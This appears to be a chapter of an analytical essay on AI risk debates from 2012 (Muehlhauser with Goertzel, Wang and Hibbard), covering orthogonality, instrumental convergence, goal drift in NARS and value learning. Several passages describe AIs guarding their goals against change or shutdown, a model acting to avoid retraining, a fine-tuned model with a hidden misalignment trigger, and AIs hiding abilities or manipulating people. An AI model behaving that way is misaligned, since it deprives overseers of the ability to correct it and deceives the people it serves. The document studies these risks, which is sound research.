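Goertzel acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for this. He added that Muehlhauser had none to show that the Mickey Mouse machine was possible in the real world, although the Institute paid people to think about such things full time.

A real mind needs shortcuts because explicit reasoning takes so much computation, but this does not show that the shortcuts will undermine its goal. A chess program that cannot search to the end of the game uses rough rules to evaluate positions, and it still plays for checkmate. Most people who work for a company follow routines without thinking about profit, and the company can remain profitable for decades because someone eventually replaces the routines that lose money. It may even switch from milling paper to making telephones, which greatly changes its instrumental goals but not its final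 one. But organisations sometimes stop pursuing what their founders wanted, because the staff come to care about the routines themselves. Whether a machine keeps its final goal depends largely on whether something in it keeps checking its habits against that goal and can correct them.

A LessWrong commenter on the dialogue thought the two sides were imagining different machines. People around the Institute tended to think of an AGI as a program, something like AIXI, while Goertzel thought of it as at least partly like a person. The commenter noted that many designs lie between AIXI and a copy of a human brain, and suggested that each side start with the kind of machine the other had in mind. Doing so would probably not settle everything, but the difference between the imagined machines explains how Goertzel could expect goals to last in GOLEM and not in the machines people could actually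 build.

### Possible in principle, likely in practice

When the dialogue resumed in April, Muehlhauser asked Goertzel which parts of Bostrom's paper did not persuade him. The paper's first main claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

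Goertzel replied that Bostrom's thesis might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He seriously doubted that a given level of intelligence was likely to go with any given goal in practice. He proposed an alternative "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world different levels of intelligence will be highly correlated with different probability distributions over final goals. He accused Bostrom of thinking about intelligence in a mathematical vacuum.

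Goertzel's and Bostrom's theses are compatible. Suppose that one in ten of the least capable AIs that people build has a pointless final goal, but only one in a million of the most capable. Intelligence and goals are then strongly correlated, as Goertzel believed, and a brilliant machine with a pointless goal is still possible, as Bostrom believed. Bostrom made much the same point in a footnote, where he wrote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans.

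The orthogonality thesis is therefore a good answer to the claim that a superintelligent machine is bound to be kind, but a poor argument that the machines people build will probably be dangerous, because that depends on the probabilities Goertzel was asking about. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending a claim about what is possible and then proceeding as though people should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the thesis more carefully, as one of several premises in the argument for catastrophe, and takes it to mean roughly that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

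Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edited with others, distinguishes the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist from the stronger claim that their existence involves no extra difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. He imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. The example is convincing about planning, since the steps are the same whether or not the planner cares about paperclips for their own sake. But the people in it want wealth throughout. None of them has to keep wanting paperclips while their mind changes beyond recognition, which is what Goertzel found implausible.

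Goertzel singled out one of Bostrom's claims about practice. Bostrom wrote that building a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would be no less possible than building one that valued human welfare, and "probably technically easier". Goertzel objected that he gave no evidence for this. Bostrom thought simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like values. This is plausible as far as writing the goal down is concerned, since a program that calculates pi is a few lines long and nobody knows how to specify human welfare in code.

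Goertzel thought that a goal as simple as calculating digits of pi did not need superintelligence, and that a superintelligence connected to the real world would very likely lose it and adopt a less idiotic one. A LessWrong reader replied that pi was a terrible example, because plenty of people who do not have pi "anywhere in their utility function" happily spend their lives on it, proving theorems, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers to calculate more digits. There is always another digit, so a machine with the goal of calculating digits could use any amount of intelligence and hardware.

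Another reader made what I think is a better objection. A machine has access to the world only through its sensors, and it cannot sense the number of paperclips in the universe. A paperclip maximiser with a badly defined goal might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and register its goal as met. So it may be harder than it looks to give a machine a pointless goal about the outside world, such as Mickey Mouse. Unfortunately, human welfare is also a goal about the outside world, so builders who cannot solve this problem for paperclips will also have trouble solving it for people.

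*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closer to Goertzel's thesis. It argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to develop together, but much weaker evidence about which values a machine will have. A system that developed its intelligence while making paperclips would presumably also learn what it needed to make them.

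### Why an agent would guard its goal

Muehlhauser's main reason for expecting the machine to keep its goal came from *The basic AI drives*, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Goertzel and Wang had co-edited the conference proceedings in which it appeared, those of the first AGI conference (Omohundro 2008), so both critics had known the argument for years.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot to explain why a system would keep its goal. A robot that can foresee the effects of its actions will realise that changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards. Making itself a faster learner would improve its chess from then on, but changing its goal would make its future self work for something else, which would be a disaster by its present standards. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot resists even an attempt to make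 it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because its future actions are more likely to achieve those goals if it still has them. He called this "goal-content integrity". He restricted the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns.

Suppose the Mickey Mouse machine is considering whether to replace its goal with that of curing disease. It measures success in units of Mickey Mouse images. To use invented numbers, it expects 100 units if it keeps its goal and 3 if it changes, since a machine devoted to medicine might still make a few images for children's wards. It therefore keeps its goal. It may know that it would be glad to have changed, but it judges the choice by its current goal, which assigns no value to being glad about medicine.

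An agent may have reason to change its goals in some exceptional cases. Omohundro imagined a very poor system accepting payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system agreeing to partial changes to avoid destruction. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. These cases mostly follow the same logic as goal preservation, since the change serves the agent's present goals.

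Humans are a more awkward case because, as Bostrom noted, they often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone may decide to have a child expecting to come to love it for its own sake, even if they do not much like children at the time. He suggested that this drift often happens because people do not know precisely what their goals are. This seems similar to Goertzel's picture of a mind that depends partly on implicit processes. Omohundro expected powerful AIs to deal with the problem by working out their goals and representing them explicitly, so that later versions could preserve them.

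Goertzel rejected Omohundro's argument because he thought it relied on evolutionary ideas. He thought it might hold for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but not for a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than human ones. Muehlhauser agreed that a population of competing AIs was unlikely but had never thought the argument needed one. Muehlhauser seems to be right about goal preservation. Omohundro did argue that agents tend to become rational because competitors in markets and in nature punish irrational behaviour. But the chess robot has a reason to keep its goal even if it is alone in the universe. Omohundro also expected a self-improving system to look for its own weaknesses without waiting for a rival to exploit them.

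In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality is about taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has. They call this a timing problem.

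This argument is more useful for judging what counts as irrational than for predicting what the Mickey Mouse machine would do. When the machine decides whether to rewrite its goal, it still has the old one, by which rewriting scores 3 and keeping the goal scores 100. A machine built to take the action with the highest score will not rewrite its goal, whether or not doing so would be irrational. The argument is more relevant to an agent that can stop wanting something without choosing to. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tested Bostrom's claims with decision theory by supposing that an agent's intrinsic desires are randomly selected. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that even this sceptical analysis finds a bias toward preserving desires.

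Researchers have also reported experiments in which they told a language model that training would change its values, and it sometimes behaved in ways that could help it avoid the change.

### Changes that nobody chooses

Goertzel's drift is a different matter, because the machine does not choose it. Suppose that a machine revises itself 100 times on its way to superintelligence, and that each revision carries an independent 2 per cent chance of altering its final goal by accident. The probability that the original goal survives intact is

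0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The machine could refuse every proposal to change its goal and still have only about a 13 per cent chance of keeping it. The 2 per cent and the scores of 100 and 3 are invented, and nobody in the dialogue gave a figure. The example shows that Muehlhauser could be right about what a machine would choose while Goertzel was right about what would happen to it.

However, a machine that cares about its goal will also care about accidents. Suppose it expects 100 units if its goal survives all the revisions and 3 if it does not. Its expected score from going ahead is then about 16. If it could get 40 units by staying as it is, it should not revise itself. If it could first reduce the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent per revision, the goal would survive with probability 0.90, the expected score would rise to about 91, and it should go ahead. So it has good reason to work hard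 to make its revisions safe. Omohundro made this point in his talk, saying that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He expected such systems to study themselves in detail before they modified anything.

Whether a machine could preserve its goals well enough while revising itself depends on how those goals are stored. If the goal is a formula in a file, the machine can check that each new version has the same formula. If the goal is spread across thousands of habits and learned associations, there may be nothing as easy to compare. The machine also checks each revision with the mind it has at the time. If it misses a small change to its goal, it has as much reason to protect the altered goal as it had to protect the original. It will then compare the next revision with the altered goal, so trying to preserve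 its goal can keep the mistake in place.

Even a perfectly copied formula might not preserve the goal, because the meaning of its terms can change. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that a machine devoted to paperclips would have to redefine "paperclip" each time it adopted a new theory of the world, and that a competitor could spend that effort on something else. The Mickey Mouse machine would have the same problem if it discovered that molecules were not what it had supposed. Bostrom said in a footnote that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes might have to translate its goal into the new picture. By then, only the machine would be in a position to decide whether the translation was faithful.

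Drift is therefore a serious possibility, but Goertzel needed the machine to drift away from pointless goals and towards something people could live with. The calculation gives an 87 per cent chance that the original goal changes, but it doesn't show what would replace it. The machine could exchange a pointless goal involving Mickey Mouse for an equally pointless one involving Donald Duck, which would help nobody. If OpenCog started out benevolent, as Goertzel expected, its benevolence would also have a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100 revisions.

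Some writers argue that competition determines the direction in which an AI's goals drift. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep it up for a while, but eventually a tiny disturbance knocks it over. It argues that AIs that waste effort on paperclips lose out to AIs that do not, until only the goal of continuing to exist remains. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, but denies that love for humans follows. It concedes that a machine with a pointless goal might win quickly and then suppress its rivals, though the machine would still need a great deal of intelligence to stay in control.

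Neither argument would have helped Goertzel much. He had dismissed Omohundro's reasoning because he doubted that the future would contain a population of AIs competing for resources, and without competitors, no other AI would outperform one that spent its time making images of Mickey Mouse. The essay's end point is also not obviously better for people, since an AI that used all available matter to become more intelligent would leave them no more room than one that used it to make those images.

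### "Wide range" and "nearly all"

Bostrom's second main claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He included keeping the goal unchanged, survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi might therefore threaten people, because it could calculate more digits if it had more hardware and nobody could switch it off.

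Goertzel accepted that such things would be useful for many goals, but denied that this made agents likely to pursue them. He thought the inference depended on something like natural selection producing the agents, when careful engineers might produce them instead. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems are intelligent because they plan how to reach their goals, whereas simpler systems follow fixed rules for each situation. A system that plans will tend to include the useful steps. Designers could add rules against some of these steps, he said, but a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve its goals better without the rules and look for a way round them.

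Muehlhauser's reply works if the machine cares only about its final goal and the rules are obstacles to it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that agents may have several final goals, and that what serves one may not serve the whole set. A machine might have two final goals, proving theorems and shutting down whenever its owners ask. Staying switched on would help it prove theorems but not get everything it wants. If designers managed to give a machine the shutdown goal, goal preservation would give it a reason to keep that goal. The reply is a good argument against relying on restrictions that designers add from outside, but it leaves open how well they could do by changing what the machine wants.

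Goertzel then pointed out that Bostrom had written "a wide range" of goals and situations, not "nearly all feasible" ones, and called the wording "somewhat weaselly". A million goals are a wide range, but if a trillion are feasible, an AGI that people actually build might easily have one of the others. If Bostrom had written "nearly all", Goertzel would have been more willing to accept that agents would pursue these things, but he would have denied the premise that they were useful for nearly all goals.

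Bostrom had said something very similar. In the paragraph introducing the thesis, he wrote that there are objectives useful for "almost any final goal" and that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. The formal statement just below is weaker. Neither man mentioned this. Muehlhauser answered the complaint by encouraging readers to read the paper and make up their own minds, though the paper does contain some support for the stronger claim. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has already made them. It could still use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the agent gave up nothing to get more resources and had nothing better to do, it would go on acquiring them.

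The example depends on the resources being free, and on the agent caring about a vanishingly small chance of having miscounted. It shows how widely the reasoning can apply, but not that it applies to nearly every goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states the convergence claim for power in terms of "most possible final goals", so it addresses the stronger kind of claim that Goertzel had asked for. It finds, thirteen years after Goertzel raised the matter, that there is not yet a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim, or a formal argument for it.

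How strongly an agent would pursue these things is also uncertain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that superintelligent agents might well value keeping their options open, as humans do, but not enough to cause an existential catastrophe for it. The Mickey Mouse machine is a poor test of this because its goal requires all the matter there is. It would destroy humanity even if it sought no more power than it needed to finish the job. For a machine with a more modest goal, the danger depends much more on how far it would go to protect itself.

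Muehlhauser ended his side of the dialogue on 1 May, saying that it had reached diminishing returns. Goertzel replied that both of them were letting intuition guide their reasoning. He said the Institute's people strongly believed that intelligent systems would converge on the same goals, but could argue only that a "wide range" of them would. Similarly, he was confident that OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but could argue only that it might.

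Goertzel still thought that this put them in different positions. He argued that in a modern democratic society, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of how people behave, but a less persuasive reason to go ahead, because people usually let others act on a hunch when those others would suffer most of the harm from failure. If Goertzel's hunch about OpenCog was wrong, everyone would be harmed.

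## Whether an AI's goals come from its design or from its education

Goertzel's confidence in OpenCog depended on how people raised it, but he could not say exactly how its upbringing would affect its goals. Wang could explain this for NARS, because he had worked out rules by which its goals change with experience. His account is more definite than Goertzel's intuition about drift but less reassuring, because it does not imply that bad goals will give way to good ones.

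### Intelligence with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022) explain that such a system must have finite processing power, work in real time, and stay open to information and tasks of any content. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions, because she cannot read every relevant study before she treats a patient, and the next patient may have something she has never seen. A pocket calculator does not, because it accepts only problems for which it already has a complete procedure.

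AIXI fails Wang's definition for a different reason. He thought of intelligence as making the best use of limited means, and AIXI has unlimited computing power. At each step, it considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It has plenty to learn, but it never has to decide which hypotheses to spend time on.

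Wang's objection also had a basis in physics. Nobody can build a machine with unlimited computation, so what people prove about AIXI may be false of every machine they do build. He thought the standard ways of describing an AI's goals had a similar fault. In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he criticizes utility and reward functions for representing a goal as certain, static and complete. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer argue that decision theory is the wrong tool for AGI because it assumes knowledge and resources that a real system will not have.

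### How NARS derives its goals

Wang described the alternative in an online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, and in his paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012). Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) included the paper in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of the AGI-12 conference.

NARS starts with goals that its designers or users give it, which Wang called original goals. They can have any content. It also forms beliefs from experience. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence but never reaches 1, because new evidence may always turn up. New goals come from combining the two:

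1. NARS takes up a goal A, together with a belief that achieving B would lead to A.
2. It derives B as a possible goal. It does not commit itself to B yet, but counts the derivation as evidence that B is desirable.
3. It pools this with the evidence that its other goals provide for or against B. The result is B's desire-value, which has a frequency and a confidence just as a belief does.
4. If the desire-value is high enough, NARS starts to pursue B. From then on B competes with A, and with every other goal, for processing time.

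Hahm and colleagues give the rule for the last step. If *f* is the frequency and *c* the confidence, the expected desirability is

*d* = *c* × (*f* − 0.5) + 0.5,

and NARS may pursue the goal when *d* is above a threshold.

Suppose a hospital robot works this way and has the original goal of delivering medicines. In the simplest version of Wang's logic, *w* pieces of evidence give a confidence of *w*/(*w* + 1). If three pieces of evidence support the delivery goal and none count against it, then *f* is 1, *c* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.875. The robot learns that a full battery helps it deliver medicines, so it derives the goal of having a full battery. With one piece of evidence for this goal, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot does not pursue it yet. But a full battery also helps the robot answer patients' calls, collect trays and patrol the corridors at night. If each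 of these goals adds a piece of evidence, the total is four, so *c* rises to 0.8 and *d* to 0.9. The battery goal is now above the threshold, and its *d* is higher than that of delivering medicines.

An ordinary program would treat charging as a subroutine of delivery, so if a patient needed medicine while the battery was at 60 per cent, more than enough for the trip, the robot would set off. This robot may go to the charger instead, because when two of its goals conflict, it pursues the one with the higher desire-value. If the hospital later gives the deliveries to someone else, the robot will still have the goal of keeping its battery full.

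The robot and its numbers are invented, and the robot could correct itself, because a belief that charging now would delay the medicine counts as evidence against charging. Hahm and colleagues demonstrate this kind of correction with a NARS-controlled car that has two original goals, to drive forward and to avoid hitting pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears in the road, the car derives evidence for braking and against driving on, so it brakes. But a system that is short of time might act before it considers the right belief.

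Wang called the general phenomenon "goal alienation". He took the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 about the "functional autonomy" of human motives. A goal that began as a means becomes an end, and achieving it may not serve the original goal, or may even prevent it. Wang thought this was inevitable in a system with limited resources, because keeping track of where every goal came from takes too many of them. He also thought it was often good. People now play music and games for fun, whatever these activities were originally for, and many of the best scientists and athletes enjoy the work for its own sake. Wang argued that a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer, and concluded that banning goal alienation would rule out intelligence.

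Wang gave a good reason to expect some alienation in any real mind, but he did not show that a mind can do nothing to limit it. A mind that cannot check all its goals against their origins may still be able to check a few. For example, a doctoral student who has come to love programming can ask herself once a month whether the thesis is getting written, which takes very little time.

### What Wang and Muehlhauser said to each other

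In the dialogue of April 2012, Wang used this account to argue that a carefully designed goal system could not make an AGI safe. The designers could keep its goals fixed only by controlling everything it experienced, which he considered practically impossible. Even if they did, it could still do harm out of ignorance. A hospital robot wholly devoted to its patients might give one of them a drug without knowing that the patient was allergic to it. Wang did not think that logic or probability theory would change this, since a claim about what a machine will do in the world is an empirical conclusion, and nobody can prove it like a theorem. He also wondered who would write the specification, since people rarely agree on anything.

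For these reasons, Wang expected a friendly AI to be mainly the product of education. He said that people could no more design a safe AI than they could require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He also reversed the Institute's order of work, arguing that people could not know how to make an AGI safe before they knew how to build one, because educating it would require understanding how it learns. He expected people to learn most of this from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from their children.

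Muehlhauser first denied that his argument depended on AIXI. He and Salamon used "AGI" to mean any system that at least matched humans, in virtually every domain, at using resources efficiently to achieve its goals, so a successful NARS would count. Wang replied that a definition that covered such different systems could hardly support any interesting conclusion about all of them. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang believed that nobody would ever build an AGI in this sense, and whether humans were already close to a natural ceiling. Wang did not answer either question.

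Each of them was partly right. "Mammal" is a very broad notion, and we can conclude that bats breathe air because they are mammals, but not that they live on the ground. Muehlhauser could apply his conclusions to NARS if they followed from its ability to achieve goals alone, but not if they also required fixed goals, which NARS was designed without.

They were closer on what Bostrom called orthogonality. Wang described intelligence as "morally neutral" and said that designers could give an AGI any initial goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper about Bostrom's thesis, even draws on Wang to suggest replacing the term "intelligence" with the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. Unlike Goertzel, Wang did not claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some goals too stupid to keep.

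Muehlhauser's second reply was the argument for goal preservation, which he applied only to final goals. He added that if we know an advanced AGI's final goals, we can predict roughly what it will achieve, but not how. For example, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes will almost certainly do it, even if nobody can predict which buttons it will press.

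He also denied that safety research had to wait for a working AGI. For instance, he said nobody knew precisely what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists could already work on that. This seems right, and Wang himself had given a reason for it when he asked where the specifications would come from. Educating an AI raises the same question, because a teacher also has to decide what to teach, and parents disagree about this as much as anyone.

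Muehlhauser and Wang differed less than one might expect on whether safety could be guaranteed. Muehlhauser admitted that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it looked impossible at the time. He recommended working on it anyway because it might be the only way to secure a good future. *Position Paper* (2025) argues for what it calls bounded alignment. It repeats Wang's complaint in stronger terms, saying that to aim for perfectly safe AGI is to misunderstand general intelligence. But someone can accept this and still want to know, before a particular design is switched on, how far it falls short of perfect safety.

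The two men disagreed much more about what to do in the meantime. Wang said that only more research on all the related topics would make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning would justify research on how to make the virologist Ron Fouchier's altered version of the H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier to humans. A LessWrong reader objected that scientists already knew a lot about flu, and thought a fairer comparison was telling Dmitri Ivanovsky, who discovered viruses in 1892, not to study them until he knew it was safe. This is a good reply to the flu example, but the viruses Ivanovsky studied were already infecting plants, whereas AGI researchers would be creating the thing they wanted to study.

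### Whether NARS has a final goal to protect

Wang divided goals into original and derived, according to where they came from, while Muehlhauser divided them into final and instrumental, according to why the system pursues them now. A derived goal can become final. The hospital robot's goal of having a full battery is derived, and at first it is instrumental. Once the robot seeks a full battery whether or not this helps with anything else, the goal has become final in Muehlhauser's sense, though nobody chose it.

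Muehlhauser's reply did not fully answer the objection. He accepted that instrumental goals could change while final goals stayed the same, but in NARS an instrumental goal can become a final one, and an original goal can lose so much priority that it hardly affects the system's behavior. NARS has no component whose goal the rest of the system exists to serve. Hahm and colleagues say that over a very long life, NARS may acquire an entirely new set of goals in place of those its programmers gave it.

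Wang, however, never really addressed the argument for goal preservation. He told Muehlhauser that he had not been able to get hold of Bostrom's paper, and the dialogue ended ten days later. NARS could use its own rules to reach the argument's conclusion. If it had the goal of delivering medicines and believed that it would deliver fewer without that goal, it could derive the further goal of preserving it. The derived goal would have its own desire-value and compete with the rest, so the protection would be a matter of degree. The robot might well also protect charging, which is by now the stronger goal.

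A system might protect its goals more strongly as it matured. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang expected that a system might eventually settle into a fairly stable set of long-term goals, something like a personality. Muehlhauser was talking about advanced AGIs, and an advanced NARS with a settled personality might resist change much as he predicted. It would then be protecting goals shaped by its experience, which could be quite different from any its designers wrote down.

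Wang responded to Omohundro's related claim that almost any AGI would want to protect itself and acquire resources. A LessWrong link post of October 2012 quotes the passage from his paper. He thought AGIs would very likely form these goals, but denied that they would pursue them at all costs. He argued that everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if they took over, and that most people have other goals that keep these in check. His solution for both humans and machines was to stop such a goal from becoming dominant.

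This is a better answer than denying that the goals will form, and it describes ordinary people well. But by Wang's account, when several goals benefit from the same means, that means can gain a higher priority than any of the goals, as happened with the robot's battery. Money, computing power and survival are useful for many goals, so they should have more evidence in their favour than almost anything else. They might then be especially likely to dominate in NARS, unless its experience also provided strong reasons against them.

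### Unreliable education as a reason for caution

The first LessWrong readers to comment on the dialogue accepted Wang's comparison with children but thought it weakened his case. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who "routinely grow up to be awful people", and that an AGI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. The reader concluded that Wang had given a grand rebuttal of spending more on AI safety but no argument against spending less on AI capabilities.

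Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, and very few become Genghis Khan. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with vastly superhuman power. That question is hard to answer from experience, since every person we know of has needed other people's cooperation. Another commenter suggested that an AGI's teachers could control its development to a degree unimaginable with a child. If a lesson went wrong, they could presumably start again from a saved copy.

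Children are also born with many dispositions. As one reader observed, no amount of education would make humans as self-sacrificing as worker ants. A parent who teaches a child to be kind relies on the child's ability to feel pain and its wish to be liked. Wang accepted that an AGI's initial goals matter, but if its builders have to supply the equivalent of these dispositions before the lessons can work, they still face a large part of the design problem.

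Wang returned to the subject with two other AGI researchers in *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang 2015). They argue that the first AGI will have to start out ignorant and fairly harmless, however powerful it may later become. Its teachers can watch for signs that it is improving itself quickly or gathering resources, and should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. The three researchers acknowledge that a superior intelligence might hide its abilities or charm its way out of confinement, but say that a baby AGI could do neither. They expect some chance to intervene, since even in the most dramatic forecasts an AI does not go from harmless to threatening in a single step. They also doubt that a fallible AI with many goals would try to destroy humanity, because it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was lying in wait.

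This partly answers the readers, since it gives a reason to think that early mistakes would be survivable. It is a weaker answer for the period between infancy and adulthood. At some point the pupil becomes able to hide things from its teachers, and they need to know before then whether the education is working. The paper also says that nobody can predict the medium-term behaviour of an adaptive system in a complex environment, even with its full source code. If so, the teachers' comfort with the AI at one stage is poor evidence of how it will behave at the next.

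### What training does to a language model

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that training a large language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. The researchers took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

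In the most informative comparison, the flawed code stayed the same, but users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model malicious in general. The effect of the training apparently depended on what the flawed code implied about whoever was writing it. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Its broader misbehaviour then appeared only with the trigger, so someone who did not know about it could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

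Wang could point out that the model's earlier training was meant to make it helpful and harmless, and that a small amount of new experience undermined this. The readers who criticised him could reply that the model's bad behaviour spread well beyond the narrow habit in the examples. Developers who get results like these do not yet understand how their training affects the model, and the version with the trigger is a problem for a plan that relies on watching the model's behaviour. More encouragingly for Wang, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign an affected model. That works if the developers notice the problem and can still retrain the system.

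These experiments are only indirect evidence about NARS. The researchers altered the model from outside, whereas NARS derives new goals from its own goals and beliefs as it runs, and an alarming answer to a question does not show that a system pursues a goal over time. The experiments also make the contrast between design and education look less sharp than it did in 2012. The developers of a language model design its architecture but shape its behaviour largely by choosing what to train it on, so they have to work out both what they want it to do and what training would teach it to do that.

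## Whether a machine that can learn human values would act on them

Hibbard thought people would not have to write out a machine's values if the machine could learn them from people. In a 2001 article, he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result of this learning into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. He had been defending versions of this idea against Yudkowsky on and off for nine years when he began his dialogue with Muehlhauser.

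### The quarrel over smiling faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the mailing list SL4 that a machine given the goal of human happiness could meet it by drugging everyone, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, friends and a meaningful job, just as a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later for much more. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

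The baby example shows that simple values can grow into richer ones, at least in a human brain. But Hibbard would refuse the doll because he loves his wife and not only the sound, and it was doubtful that a machine reinforced by the sound would refuse it too.

In a draft book chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in a thread about the draft that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it better than any human at recognising expressions, so tiny pictures would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a human face. Loosemore later made a similar complaint about the Institute's scenarios in general.

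Yudkowsky thought a machine could act on the wrong values without being fooled. He answered that "The AI *is* the code" (Yudkowsky 2006), meaning that the machine does not review its code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing. A few days later, he agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smile, but said this did not settle which it would count as a good example. Suppose its trainers label three human smiles as positive and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative. The rule "a smiling human" fits all fifteen labels, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The machine may not meet a case where the two rules differ until it is too powerful for anyone to correct.

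Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) calculates how many possible rules there are for sorting images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to the power of that number. Examples alone therefore cannot pick out the right rule, and any learner needs a built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. The calculation does not show that a machine's tendency will differ from ours in the cases that matter. Children see only a tiny share of the possible images, yet they end up agreeing closely about smiles.

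On 15 June 2006, Hibbard wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do if it was reinforced for agreeing with their classifications. He had proposed a design with two layers in 2004. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by human agreement. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by human happiness as the first layer recognised it.

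Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine might then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes. He also argued that even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough, since a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The second objection is harder for Hibbard to answer, because the machine in it classifies everything correctly.

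### "Capability does not imply motivation"

When Muehlhauser and Hibbard began their dialogue in April 2012, Hibbard called the Institute "overly pessimistic" about machines learning human values. People learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, so he expected much more intelligent machines to learn this too. An accurate model of the world includes the people in it, and therefore what they care about. Yudkowsky's own Coherent Extrapolated Volition required a machine that could learn people's values and predict how they would develop. Hibbard concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also learn what humans value.

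A machine that has to outwit people seems likely to learn human values, because it would need to know what people want and fear to get past governments and armies. But it could use this knowledge against them, as a con man does when he works out what his victim cares about most. A LessWrong reader pointed out that an unfriendly AI might learn human values in order to manipulate people.

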